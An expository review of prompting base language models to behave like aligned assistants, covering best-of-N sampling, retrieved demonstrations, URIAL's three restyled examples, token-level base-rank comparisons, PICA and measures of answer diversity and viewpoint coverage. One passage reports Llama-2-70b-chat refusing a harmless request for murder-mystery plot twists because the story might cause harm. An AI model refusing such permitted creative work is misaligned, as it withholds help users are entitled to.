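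Best-of-N can only pick from the responses the model produces. If each response has a probability p of being good, the chance of getting at least one good response is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 1% and N = 16, that is about 15%. If better examples raise p to 10%, 16 responses give a chance of about 81%. Reaching that chance with p = 1% would take 168 responses.

As a rough illustration, best-of-N without demonstrations raised Llama-2-7B's score only from −31 to −23 in the ICDPO experiments, while a single answer with demonstrations scored 55. However, Llama-2-chat scored the candidates, and a dedicated reward model might have chosen better.

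In Best-of-Better-N, the model that will answer the query first rewrites the retrieved responses in the format and style of the task, and the rewritten versions go into its prompt. In tests on safety and maths, Lei and colleagues got better results from the same number of responses, and needed fewer responses to reach a given level of performance. They also analyse mathematically how examples shift a model's output towards high-reward answers.

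After this restyling, the wording comes from the model that receives the examples. This may also address a problem in ICDPO, where GPT-3.5-turbo's answers were good but seemed to make weaker demonstrations because their style was unfamiliar to the model.

Retrieving examples by reward is risky if the same reward model also selects the final answer, because its errors then affect both selections. A reward model that overrates long, confident answers would fill the prompt with them and then choose the longest, most confident response.

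A builder can also train the search program on how much each example helps. According to *SeDPO* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the usual approach is to have a language model score the candidate examples and train the search program to tell the best one from the rest. Ji and colleagues instead train it to rank the candidates. This kind of training suits tasks with known answers, where an example's usefulness is easy to measure. For a question about candle wax, the builder would again need a reward model or an LLM judge.

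### Fixed and changing prompts

Retrieval takes more computation because it makes every prompt different. With up to 3,000 tokens of examples per query, Han's method could require processing 3 million tokens of examples for 1,000 queries. *Prefix caching* lets a computer process the 1,011 tokens of URIAL's three-example prompt only once. The model still has to refer back to those tokens as it writes, so a long fixed prompt also adds computation to each query. Searching a pool of this size takes little computation.

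Song and colleagues tested how much fixed examples would lower ICDPO's scores. They tried four randomly chosen sets, using each for all queries, and the average score stayed close to the score with new random examples for each query. Caching therefore lowers scores only slightly if the examples would have been random anyway, but the best scores still required retrieval.

Whether those extra points justify the extra resources probably depends on the model. In the main test, retrieval helped LLaMA a lot but Mistral hardly at all. Mistral gained about 7 points when the demonstrations used GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, so the source of the answers matters too. A stronger, more recent model may need less help from a similar example.

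Random examples are also an easy baseline to beat. Someone using a fixed prompt would normally choose its examples carefully. Lin and colleagues, who also ran a retrieval baseline, did so for URIAL. The 15.5 points that Han measured may therefore overstate how much retrieval would improve on a carefully chosen fixed set.

A builder could get some of the benefits of both fixed and retrieved examples by putting a few fixed ones first, including clear refusals, and retrieved ones after them. The computer could then cache the fixed part, and every query would come with the same refusals. In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead remove the demonstrations once the model has written the first few tokens of its response. A vector (a list of numbers) that summarizes the demonstrations' effect inside the model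 guides the rest. They report cutting the time needed by a factor of 5.45 in one case.

Fixed prompts are also easier to check. A builder can read three examples closely before anyone uses the assistant, but would struggle to read 9,716, let alone predict which nine will be retrieved together. Retrieval does leave a record of the examples used for each answer. Han used this record to trace the roast responses to their mixed examples, but only after the model had insulted someone.

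## Three examples written to a fixed style: URIAL

URIAL puts the same three examples before every query, whereas retrieval selects examples for each query. The name is short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment", and the main idea is the restyling, in which Lin and colleagues wrote the three responses to a fixed pattern. They chose to focus on style after comparing base models with aligned ones token by token.

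### Base rank

In that comparison, the aligned model always wrote the token it ranked first. Each token in its answer has a *base rank*, η, which is the token's place in the base model's list of candidates for that position, sorted from most to least likely.

A position is *unshifted* if η = 1, *marginal* if η is 2 or 3, and *shifted* if η is above 3.

In one example, Llama-2-chat explains who created Superman. It has just written that Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster were "two American comic book", and the two models rank the next token like this:

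| Next token | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (the start of a longer word) | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |
| authors | 6.0% | 2.8% |

The aligned model picks "artists", which ranks third on the base model's list, so the position is marginal. Either word fits, since one of the two men wrote and the other drew.

In these terms, the 77.7% of positions where the two Llama-2 models agreed were unshifted, and another 14.5% were marginal. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. In the three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted, and many of the shifted words were the same across pairs.

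On its own, though, the base model would rarely write the same answer as the aligned model. If the two models agreed on each token independently 77.7% of the time, they would agree on all of the first ten tokens in about 8% of answers (0.777¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because the disagreements are concentrated near the start. Later in the answer, the base model gives the aligned model's token a probability that rises towards 1.

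One query was about the smallest breed of dog. The word "Chihuahua" was at an unshifted position, and the base model could answer fluently once its reply began with "Thank you for asking! The".

The two models also had different prompts. Llama-2-chat received its usual instructions to be safe and respectful, while the base model received a bare template. Some of the shifts in words of caution may therefore come from those instructions rather than from training.

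### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues presented these results as direct support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), and that alignment then teaches the model which formats to use with people. The hypothesis comes from the 2023 LIMA paper, in which fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples was enough to make it a good assistant.

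The token comparison supports the claim about knowledge fairly well. If the base model already ranks "Chihuahua" first, alignment training didn't have to teach it that fact. The comparison is weaker evidence that alignment changes only the format.

Base rank doesn't show how much probability the model gives a token. A token can rank first in both the base and aligned models with a probability of 20% in one and 95% in the other. *LLM Probability Concentration* measures this difference with a *branching factor*, the effective number of plausible next tokens. Alignment cut it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and from as many as 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Random sampling therefore produces much more varied openings from a base model than from an aligned one.

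Counting tokens also treats them all as equally important, though a single "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found a similar pattern in models trained for reasoning by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training left their predictions almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions under one recipe and more than 98% under another. The few tokens that do change can still matter a great deal, as the title indicates.

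Some training moves further from the base model's top choices. *Rebellious Student* (2026) introduces a training method for reasoning that often promotes tokens to which the base model gave a probability below 0.1%. The method did this more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with.

More direct tests suggest that the hypothesis holds better for style and safety than for skills. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter base model only the surface part of what an aligned model had learned. The base model's toxicity score fell from 0.77 to zero. Its accuracy on maths problems rose by 10 percentage points to 14%, but it still did worse than the fully aligned model on maths and factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) cites an earlier finding that style and format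 stop improving after about 100 training examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more. Lin and colleagues themselves say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need training.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed definitions, so critics and supporters can interpret the hypothesis differently. It proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model. URIAL's prompt would be a fairly short program of this kind. Models with further training needed much shorter programs than base models to reach the same strong performance. On this account, alignment training mostly makes existing abilities easier to access.

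Some evidence also suggests that alignment training hides knowledge. Mistral-Instruct answered no when asked whether Facebook had changed its company name, while base Mistral with URIAL's prompt correctly named Meta. Huang and colleagues tested this more broadly on 3,610 factual questions. Base Llama-2-7B scored 30.7 with only the question and 27.5 with URIAL's prompt, compared with 18.6 for Llama-2-chat and 18.2 for a version fine-tuned on LIMA. But an answer counted only if the fact appeared in its first sentence, so a chatty opening could lower the score. When they removed only the Markdown formatting from URIAL's prompt, its score dropped to 17.8, so the test probably measures how answers begin as well as factual knowledge.

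### How the examples were built

URIAL's three queries ask for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. A plain answer to the last query would be "Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower" and so on, in one line. URIAL's answer has the same three-part build as the other two:

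| Part | Stolen money | Detective | Renewable energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Greeting and sympathy | Greeting and a reminder of the law | Greeting and a restatement of the question |
| Middle | A clear refusal, then advice to talk to someone trusted or report the theft | Six numbered techniques | Five numbered energy sources |
| Ending | A reminder that violence solves nothing | A reminder of the suspect's rights and an offer of more help | A summary and an offer of more help |

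Each list item has a number, a topic, a colon and some details. Lin and colleagues also included words that had often appeared at shifted positions, such as "However" and "Remember". They placed rules adapted from Llama-2-chat's instructions above the examples.

The refusal is written with more care than the other examples. The assistant comforts the user, says plainly that it can't help, and suggests something better to do, rather than just replying "Sorry, I cannot answer this". The detective query sounds nearly as risky but gets a full answer. Seeing both a request to refuse and one to handle with care may help the model avoid refusing too much. When a user asked for a twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-70b-chat declined because the story might cause harm, while the base model with URIAL's prompt suggested ten twists.

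The model had learned to write a long numbered list, but the style couldn't supply different ideas to fill it. In six of those ten twists, the killer turns out to be someone previously thought to be dead, a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4, as the judge, still gave the answer 5 out of 5 for both helpfulness and depth, and praised its "10 unique ideas".

The style came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Lin and colleagues thought these models' answers were more appealing than plain ones because they were better structured, more engaging and more polite. They noticed that ChatGPT often wrote lists, and they guessed that human raters had rewarded it for doing so. People therefore designed URIAL's responses in a style they took from these models, which had probably learned it from human ratings. Lin and colleagues describe crafting the responses but don't say whether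 a model drafted any of the wording. It is reasonable to call the examples "human-written" as long as the record also includes the source of the style. Later researchers have had a model do this kind of restyling.

"Restyled" is also too weak a word for the change. The renewable energy answer has a friendlier tone than the one-line version, but it also adds an explanation of each source.

### Scores against plain and retrieved examples

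Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with three plain examples and with three examples retrieved from about 800,000 published pairs of instructions and responses. The table gives the scores for Llama-2-7B on just-eval-instruct. The average covers all six aspects, including three that the table leaves out.

| Prompt | Helpfulness | Depth | Safety | Average | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
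| No examples | 3.05 | 2.69 | 1.57 | 2.90 | 162 |
| Three plain examples | 3.32 | 2.67 | 1.97 | 3.18 | 87 |
| Three retrieved examples | 3.98 | 3.62 | 2.17 | 3.72 | 157 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.29 | 4.33 | 200 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 3.68 | 4.97 | 4.37 | 179 |
| Llama-2-chat, no examples | 4.10 | 3.91 | 5.00 | 4.47 | 247 |

URIAL's three fixed examples scored 0.61 points higher than three examples retrieved for relevance. Safety, one of six equally weighted aspects, accounts for 57% of that lead. On the other five aspects, URIAL averaged 4.34 and the retrieved examples 4.03, so a careful style added about 0.3 points for ordinary questions.

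Even that comparison changes several things at once. URIAL's prompt had written rules, an example refusal and longer responses, and the other two prompts had no written rules. The plain examples also led to answers less than half as long as URIAL's, which may have lowered their scores from the judge.

Huang and colleagues tested the rules and the examples separately, using a newer version of URIAL's prompt that replaces the detective example with a question about deep-frying a turkey. In the Markdown layout, Llama-2-7B averaged 4.30 with the examples alone and 4.19 with the rules added, so the rules can't explain most of URIAL's lead. The refusal might explain much of the lead in safety, at least for small models, but Lin and colleagues didn't test Llama-2-7B without it.

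They did drop it for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, keeping the rules and only the renewable energy example. This model still scored 4.88 for safety, against 4.96 with all three examples. The rules alone may be enough for a large model to refuse when it should. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.43 for safety with the rules and no examples, while the 7-billion-parameter model scored only 3.19.

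With URIAL, stronger base models scored higher than their trained counterparts. Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 and Mistral-Instruct 4.44. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 4.74 and its chat version 4.67, close to the 4.75 of GPT-3.5-turbo. Human annotators saw much less difference. When they compared answers to 100 queries, they called 71% of the Mistral pairs and 75% of the Llama-2 pairs ties, but in the rest they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the trained model. The project's code repository also lists head-to-head results on AlpacaEval's questions, where Mistral with URIAL won 32% of comparisons on helpfulness, lost 29%, and tied the others.

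URIAL did worse on other tests. Zhao and colleagues found that it trailed instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench. Huang and colleagues used IF-Eval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. Llama-2-7B averaged 26.5% with no examples, 20.6% with URIAL's prompt and 41.5% after chat training. Seeing three answers in one fixed form may make a model less able to write in another form when a user asks for it. For the 70-billion-parameter model, URIAL's prompt made almost no difference (31.1% against 30.9%), but chat training raised the score to 45.5%.

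### Adding five more examples

For the eight-example version, Lin and colleagues added one example each on maths, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety. Llama-2-7B's safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, while its helpfulness score fell from 4.22 to 4.08 and its scores on the other four aspects fell by 0.02 to 0.20 points. The average across all six aspects still rose slightly, from 4.33 to 4.37.

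Whether the eight-example version is an improvement depends on what people will ask the assistant. If nearly all of them want help with things like candle wax and homework, it is slightly worse and takes up twice the space.

Mistral-7B's safety score had less room to improve and rose from 4.92 to 5.00, while its helpfulness score fell from 4.57 to 4.52 and its average from 4.63 to 4.62. Lin and colleagues added all five examples at once, so their test can't separate the effect of the second safety example, the obvious explanation for the safer answers, from that of a longer prompt.

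### How much a second set can prove

To see whether the choice of examples mattered, Lin and colleagues wrote another set of three and tried it with Mistral-7B. The model averaged 4.64 with the new set and 4.63 with the original. They concluded that URIAL is robust to changes in its examples.

One alternative set is weak evidence for that. Two scores that differ by 0.01 give an estimated standard deviation across sets of about 0.007. But with only two scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends to about 0.23, assuming normally distributed scores. That is more than the 0.19 points by which URIAL beat Mistral-Instruct.

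The second set also came from the same researchers, who presumably followed the same pattern. If so, the test shows that the topics can change while the style stays the same, but not what happens with another writer or style. Mistral-7B's scores for clarity and safety were also already above 4.8, so a better set had little room to raise them.

Weaker models seem to depend more on the examples. When Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's queries but replaced its responses with GPT-4's, Llama-2-7B fell from 4.19 to 3.84, while the 70-billion-parameter model fell only from 4.83 to 4.81. Across all the combinations of layout, rules and responses they tried, the best and worst averages differed by 0.47 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.20 for the 13-billion one and 0.07 for the 70-billion one.

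Liu and colleagues also prompted Llama-2-7B with general rules and three carefully designed examples of their own, and tested it on just-eval-instruct. Its six scores averaged 3.51, far below URIAL's 4.33, and its safety score was just 1.98. A stricter judge is unlikely to be the main reason, because Llama-2-chat averaged 4.51 in their tests and 4.47 in those of Lin and colleagues. Other settings did differ, since the base model without examples averaged 2.42 in one set of tests and 2.90 in the other. Still, the wide gap between the two prompts' scores also suggests that three careful examples don't automatically work as well as URIAL's.

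AI2 now recommends two newer sets of examples instead of the original. It describes one as safer and the other as having no refusal, so anyone using URIAL still has to choose between them.

### Removing the examples after ten tokens

If base and aligned models disagree mostly at the start of a response, demonstrations may be needed mostly there too. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on 100 conversations from UltraChat, a published collection, by measuring how far Llama-2-7B's predictions at each token changed when demonstrations came before the conversation. The predictions changed a lot at the separator (the few tokens between the query and the response) and at the start of the response, but hardly changed later in the response.

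As a control, the researchers compared two different sets of demonstrations. The predictions at the separator were very similar with either set, so having demonstrations mattered more at that point than which ones they were.

This alone doesn't prove that the model could do without the demonstrations later in an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* found that text tends to become easier to predict as an answer goes on. Any two prompts would therefore probably lead to similar predictions near the end. A better test is to remove the demonstrations and see what the model writes.

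Liu and colleagues did this with *Progressive In-Context Alignment* (PICA), which has two stages:

1. The model writes the first ten tokens of its response with the demonstrations in its prompt. Meanwhile, a program saves the model's internal values at the separator, from the first L layers of the network.
2. The program removes the demonstrations. The model continues from the query and its ten tokens, with the saved values in place of those it would normally compute at the separator.

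The table shows how often each version won against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval's questions, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Demonstrations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 33.7% | 43.3% |
| In the prompt throughout | 42.5% | 59.8% | 62.0% |
| For the first ten tokens only | 42.1% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| As saved values only | 36.5% | 53.6% | 61.2% |
| For ten tokens, then as saved values (PICA) | 45.9% | 62.8% | 66.4% |

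Removing the demonstrations after ten tokens, without replacing them, changed the win rate by less than two percentage points. This strongly supports the idea that the demonstrations matter mainly at the start.

PICA's lead over ordinary demonstrations is less certain. The researchers chose the number of layers, L, by win rate on AlpacaEval and then reported the lead on the same test, so some of it may come from tuning L to that test.

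The win rates also don't reflect a loss of detail. On just-eval-instruct, Llama-2-13B scored 4.37 for depth with demonstrations throughout and 3.60 when it had them for only ten tokens. The saved values raised the score to 4.16. A good opening seems to be enough to keep the model on the question, but the examples continue to make its answers fuller after that.

Lists are the main exception. PICA often did badly on requests for lists, such as a list of famous world music artists. Liu and colleagues examined these answers token by token and found that the demonstrations' influence rose again at the start of each item. They think this is because the items are fairly independent, so the model starts afresh with each one. Two of URIAL's three examples teach the model to answer in numbered lists, the format in which removing the demonstrations would hurt its answers most.

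## The same questions answered by people and by models

URIAL did better than plain and retrieved examples, but the sets differed in both queries and responses. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, kept URIAL's three queries and replaced the responses with those of an aligned model, which they call the *teacher*. The teacher was Llama-2-chat for base Llama-2-7B and Mistral-Instruct for base Mistral-7B.

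They describe URIAL's original responses as human-written, though the style came from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Llama-2-chat's responses are longer than URIAL's. On renewable energy, URIAL lists five sources and Llama-2-chat lists ten, partly by separating tidal and wave power from hydropower. One of the ten, hydrogen fuel cells, isn't an energy source. For the detective question, Llama-2-chat gives ten techniques instead of six, and one of them contains the nonsense word "Buccolailling". In both sets, the answer about torturing the friend is a clear refusal. Replacing URIAL's answers with Llama-2-chat's therefore changed the length and the number of list items and added some mistakes, as well as changing who wrote the answers.

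### The prompts

Lake and colleagues tried seven prompts in all:

| Prompt | Example queries | Example responses |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | None | None |
| Human answers | URIAL's three | URIAL's originals |
| Teacher answers | URIAL's three | Teacher's |
| Random queries | Three other test questions, chosen at random | Teacher's |
| Nearest queries | The three test questions most similar to the new one | Teacher's |
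| Nearest answers | The three test questions whose teacher answers are most similar to the teacher's answer to the new one | Teacher's |
| Summaries | URIAL's three, each with a summary of its response | Teacher's |

The last two prompts need the teacher's answer to the new question, which a builder wouldn't normally have. For the summaries prompt, GPT-4 condenses that answer into two or three sentences, which the base model receives before it responds. The result shows what the base model can write when given the gist of the teacher's answer.

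The test questions came from two published sets. One has 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as "Is Pluto a planet?" The other has 50 open-ended questions from LIMA, such as "Why can parrots talk?" The base model answered each question five times, with moderately random sampling.

### Self-Sim and Max-Sim

Lake and colleagues measured similarity by counting shared words. A program removes common words such as "the" and "with", reduces the rest to their stems so that "scraping" matches "scraped", and keeps each stem once. For two responses with sets of stems A and B, the overlap is

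J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two responses is the number of word stems in both divided by the number in at least one. *Self-Sim* is the average overlap between all pairs of a model's responses to the same question, so a higher value means less variety. *Max-Sim* is the highest overlap between any of the base model's responses and a single response from the teacher. Both measures are averages over all the questions.

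Here is a small example with three invented responses to the candle wax question:

| Writer | Response | Stems |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, A | "Scrape off the wax, then iron the cloth through brown paper." | scrape, wax, iron, cloth, brown, paper |
| Base model, B | "Freeze the cloth and scrape off the wax." | freeze, cloth, scrape, wax |
| Base model, C | "Cover the wax with paper and iron it." | cover, wax, paper, iron |
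| Teacher | "Harden the wax with ice, then scrape it off the cloth." | harden, wax, ice, scrape, cloth |

A and B share three of seven stems, as do A and C, while B and C share only one of seven. Self-Sim is therefore (3/7 + 3/7 + 1/7) / 3 ≈ 0.33. The overlaps with the teacher are 3/8 for A, 3/6 for B and 1/8 for C, so Max-Sim is 0.50.

B gives the same advice as the teacher but scores only 0.50, because "freeze" and "harden with ice" share no stems. So a score well below 1 can still mean close agreement.

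### How close each prompt came to the teacher

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on the LIMA questions.

| Prompt | Max-Sim (best of five) | Average of the five | Self-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Human answers | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Teacher answers | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Random queries | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Nearest queries | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Nearest answers | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
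| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The human answers raised Max-Sim by 0.08, and replacing them with the teacher's added 0.03. On the disputed questions, Max-Sim rose from 0.11 with no examples to 0.24 with human answers and 0.26 with the teacher's. Most of the shift towards the teacher therefore came from URIAL's original prompt rather than the teacher's wording.

Some of that small gain may come from length. If a response has half as many different stems as the teacher's, its overlap can't exceed 0.5 even when every stem matches. The teacher's examples led to longer responses, which can overlap more with the teacher's long ones.

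An overlap of 0.28 may also have little to do with imitating Llama-2-chat in particular. GPT-3.5-turbo, a different company's model, reached 0.29 against Llama-2-chat on the same questions without any examples. Two competent assistants probably share about that many words when they answer the same question.

Choosing similar queries made no difference here. The LIMA set is small, so the nearest of the other 49 questions may not be very similar. But nearest and random queries also tied, at 0.27, on the 434 disputed questions. These results don't conflict with Han's gain from retrieval, which was measured by the judge's preferences and not by similarity to one model.

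Lake and colleagues concluded that a well-prompted base model can be about as similar to the teacher as the teacher is to itself. For Llama-2 on the LIMA questions, they compared the summaries prompt's score of 0.33 with Llama-2-chat's Self-Sim of 0.34. But the 0.33 is for the best of five responses, while the 0.34 is an average over pairs. The comparable average for the summaries prompt is 0.28. On the disputed questions the gap between the averages is wider, with 0.25 for the summaries prompt and 0.36 for Llama-2-chat.

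Mistral did better. On the LIMA questions, its average overlap with the teacher was 0.31 with summaries, slightly above the teacher's Self-Sim of 0.29. On the disputed questions it fell short again, at 0.29 against 0.35. Lake and colleagues used the best of five responses because they expected a base model to vary more and wanted to know whether any of its responses came close. That is a reasonable test of what a base model can do, but a user usually gets one response.

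High overlap doesn't guarantee the same content either. One disputed question was whether the entropy of the universe always increases. The base model's response with a summary had an overlap of 0.50 with Llama-2-chat's and concluded that it does. Llama-2-chat's response said the same in its first paragraph but concluded that entropy doesn't necessarily always increase.

### Whether the answers were better

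GPT-4 also scored the responses from 1 to 5, using the same aspects as just-eval-instruct except safety. These are the scores for Llama-2-7B with URIAL's three queries:

| Test questions | Example responses | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | Human | 4.00 | 4.72 | 3.64 | 3.18 | 3.79 | 201 |
| Disputed | Teacher | 4.29 | 4.82 | 4.01 | 3.77 | 3.50 | 270 |
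| LIMA | Human | 4.34 | 4.88 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 3.86 | 268 |
| LIMA | Teacher | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.71 | 4.04 | 4.04 | 395 |

The teacher's answers made better demonstrations than URIAL's originals in nine of the ten comparisons. Depth improved most, rising by almost 0.6 on both sets of questions. Only engagement on the disputed questions fell, perhaps because the originals are chattier.

These gains came with responses that were 34% longer on the disputed questions and 47% longer on LIMA. Lake and colleagues didn't correct for the judge's likely preference for longer answers. Some of the extra depth is probably real, since a longer answer can hold more detail. The increase in factuality is harder to explain by length, although a judge may also trust a detailed answer more. A set of longer human-written responses would have shown whether length explained the gains.

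Answers that are more like the teacher's are also not necessarily better. On the LIMA questions, the summaries prompt brought the base model closer to Llama-2-chat than the nearest-queries prompt did (0.33 against 0.28), but its helpfulness score was lower (4.60 against 4.74). GPT-3.5-turbo scored 4.90 for helpfulness with an overlap of only 0.29. Similarity to the teacher is useful for studying what alignment training changes, but the quality scores are a better guide for choosing an assistant's demonstrations.

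### Less variety between answers

Alignment made repeated answers more alike, as measured by Self-Sim. On the LIMA questions, Self-Sim was 0.11 for the base model, 0.24 with URIAL and 0.34 for Llama-2-chat. URIAL's prompt produced more than half of the increase without any training. The teacher's answers raised Self-Sim slightly further, to 0.27.

Lake and colleagues argue that most of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping, and that aligned models present more of the useful variety within each answer. They describe this as a shift from *distributional pluralism*, where a model's repeated answers to a question reflect the range of opinions in a population, to *Overton pluralism*, where a single answer presents all the reasonable views. Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the range of views people accept in public debate.

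Suppose a base model answers the wax question five times. It recommends ironing in two answers, freezing in two and setting fire to the tablecloth in one. An aligned model recommends both ironing and freezing every time. Its answers vary less, but each is more complete, and the only suggestion missing is the dangerous one.

Two tests support this account. In the first, GPT-4 rated how helpful each base model response was and how much of its content also appeared in Llama-2-chat's response. Responses with a lot of content missing from Llama-2-chat's were mostly unhelpful. In the second, GPT-4 labeled the responses to the disputed questions "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while aligned responses presented both sides much more often. Llama-2-chat and the base model with URIAL were also more consistent from one response to the next.

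GPT-4 gives both ratings in the first test, and it could rate an unusual but sensible view as unhelpful because a typical assistant wouldn't express it. The test also compares the aligned model only with its base model, so, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge, it can't detect views that both models leave out.

### Testing the claim against people's views

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of people's views an answer covers. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions on subjects such as gun control and religion. Each participant wrote an opinion on three questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a group's viewpoint as covered if the group gave the answer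 an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

For a question x with a set of reasonable views W(x), the score for a model M is

coverage(M, x) = (number of views in W(x) that M's answer covers) / |W(x)|

On gun control the researchers found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 2/6 ≈ 0.33.

The eight models averaged 0.39 across the questions. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.169, so a typical answer covered a little over two viewpoints out of about six. This partly supports Lake and colleagues, because one aligned answer does cover several views. But a typical answer also left out more than half of the views, and labeling it "both" would hide those omissions when a question has more than two sides.

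Combining the answers from all eight models raised coverage to 0.687, so asking several models can produce views that a single answer leaves out. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025. They didn't test base models, so their results can't show whether alignment increased or reduced coverage.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out that a coverage score can only rise as an answer adds perspectives, even if readers find the longer answer worse. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with *validity*, the share of the model's views that people actually support. If people hold four views and an answer presents six, including three of those four, its coverage is 3/4 but its validity is only 3/6. Lake and colleagues suggested that length may reflect Overton pluralism, but length doesn't distinguish an answer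 that covers views people hold from one padded with views nobody holds.

Coverage also depends on how the user asks. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with claims from real online discussions and found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief. The disputed questions in Lake and colleagues' test are neutral, so they may show aligned models at their most balanced.

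### How much of the lost variety was mistakes

The other half of the argument is that alignment mainly removes bad answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with open-ended programming tasks, running each program to see whether it worked and whether it did the same thing as another. They drew 32 programs per task and counted the distinct working programs. Models trained on human preferences produced more of these than base models or models with only instruction fine-tuning.

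Among working programs, however, preference-trained models had more duplicates than the fine-tuned ones. They still offered more variety overall because far more of their programs worked. For example, 20 working programs of 10 kinds offer more variety than 5 working programs of 5 kinds, even though half of the 20 are repeats.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the two effects using checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the loss remained among correct answers, so removing mistakes explained little of it. On one set of coding problems, 38% remained. Lake and colleagues' explanation therefore fits some tasks much better than others.

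Neither method works directly for questions of opinion, which have no correct answers to filter by. Karouzos and colleagues found some of the steepest losses of variety on such questions, up to 78% for a version of Olmo trained on reasoning text from two models. The measure compares answers with each other, so each answer could still have become more balanced.

Their results are also a reason to be careful with Self-Sim. The aligned models often used more varied words while the meanings of their answers became more alike. On story prompts, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while one of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In Lake and colleagues' experiment, the wording also became more alike, but counting words may still understate how much the ideas converged.

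These later experiments used trained models. For base models prompted with demonstrations, the direct evidence is still the rise in Self-Sim and the greater consistency that Lake and colleagues found.

### GPT-4's answers to URIAL's queries

Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their study of URIAL's prompt. They divided the prompt into the format (the template), the system text (the written rules) and the examples, and found that the examples mattered most.

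Without examples, the system text usually helped more than the format did. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter model. Given only the system text, its answers averaged eight words, and in 161 of 200 cases it started repeating the label "Query:" instead of answering.

They then replaced each of the three parts with an alternative. The new format was ChatML, which has special markers for the start and end of each turn, and the new system text came from Llama-2-chat. The new examples were GPT-4's answers to the three queries in the turkey version of URIAL. Huang and colleagues don't mention giving GPT-4 any instructions about style. Its turkey answer is a list of twelve steps, from choosing the bird to cleaning the fryer.

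The table compares the two sets of examples, each used with URIAL's usual format and system text. The middle columns average the five aspects other than safety.

| Llama-2 model | Other aspects, URIAL | Other aspects, GPT-4 | Safety, URIAL | Safety, GPT-4 | Safety, GPT-4 plus a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.04 | 3.90 | 4.97 | 3.50 | 3.88 |
| 13 billion | 4.36 | 4.39 | 4.95 | 3.84 | 4.36 |
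| 70 billion | 4.79 | 4.79 | 5.00 | 4.92 | 4.93 |

On ordinary questions, GPT-4's examples did slightly worse than URIAL's with the smallest model and about as well with the other two. The large difference was in safety. GPT-4's answer about the stolen money expresses sympathy, advises against revenge and suggests a calm talk, but never refuses the request. URIAL's answer includes the refusal "However, I cannot assist with that request."

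To test whether this mattered, Huang and colleagues inserted that sentence into GPT-4's answer. This recovered about a quarter of the lost safety score for the 7-billion-parameter model and almost half for the 13-billion one (last column). An explicit refusal therefore helps, but it explains only part of the difference. The smaller models may also have imitated the detailed suggestions in GPT-4's answers. On the safety items, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 282 words with GPT-4's examples and 95 with URIAL's.

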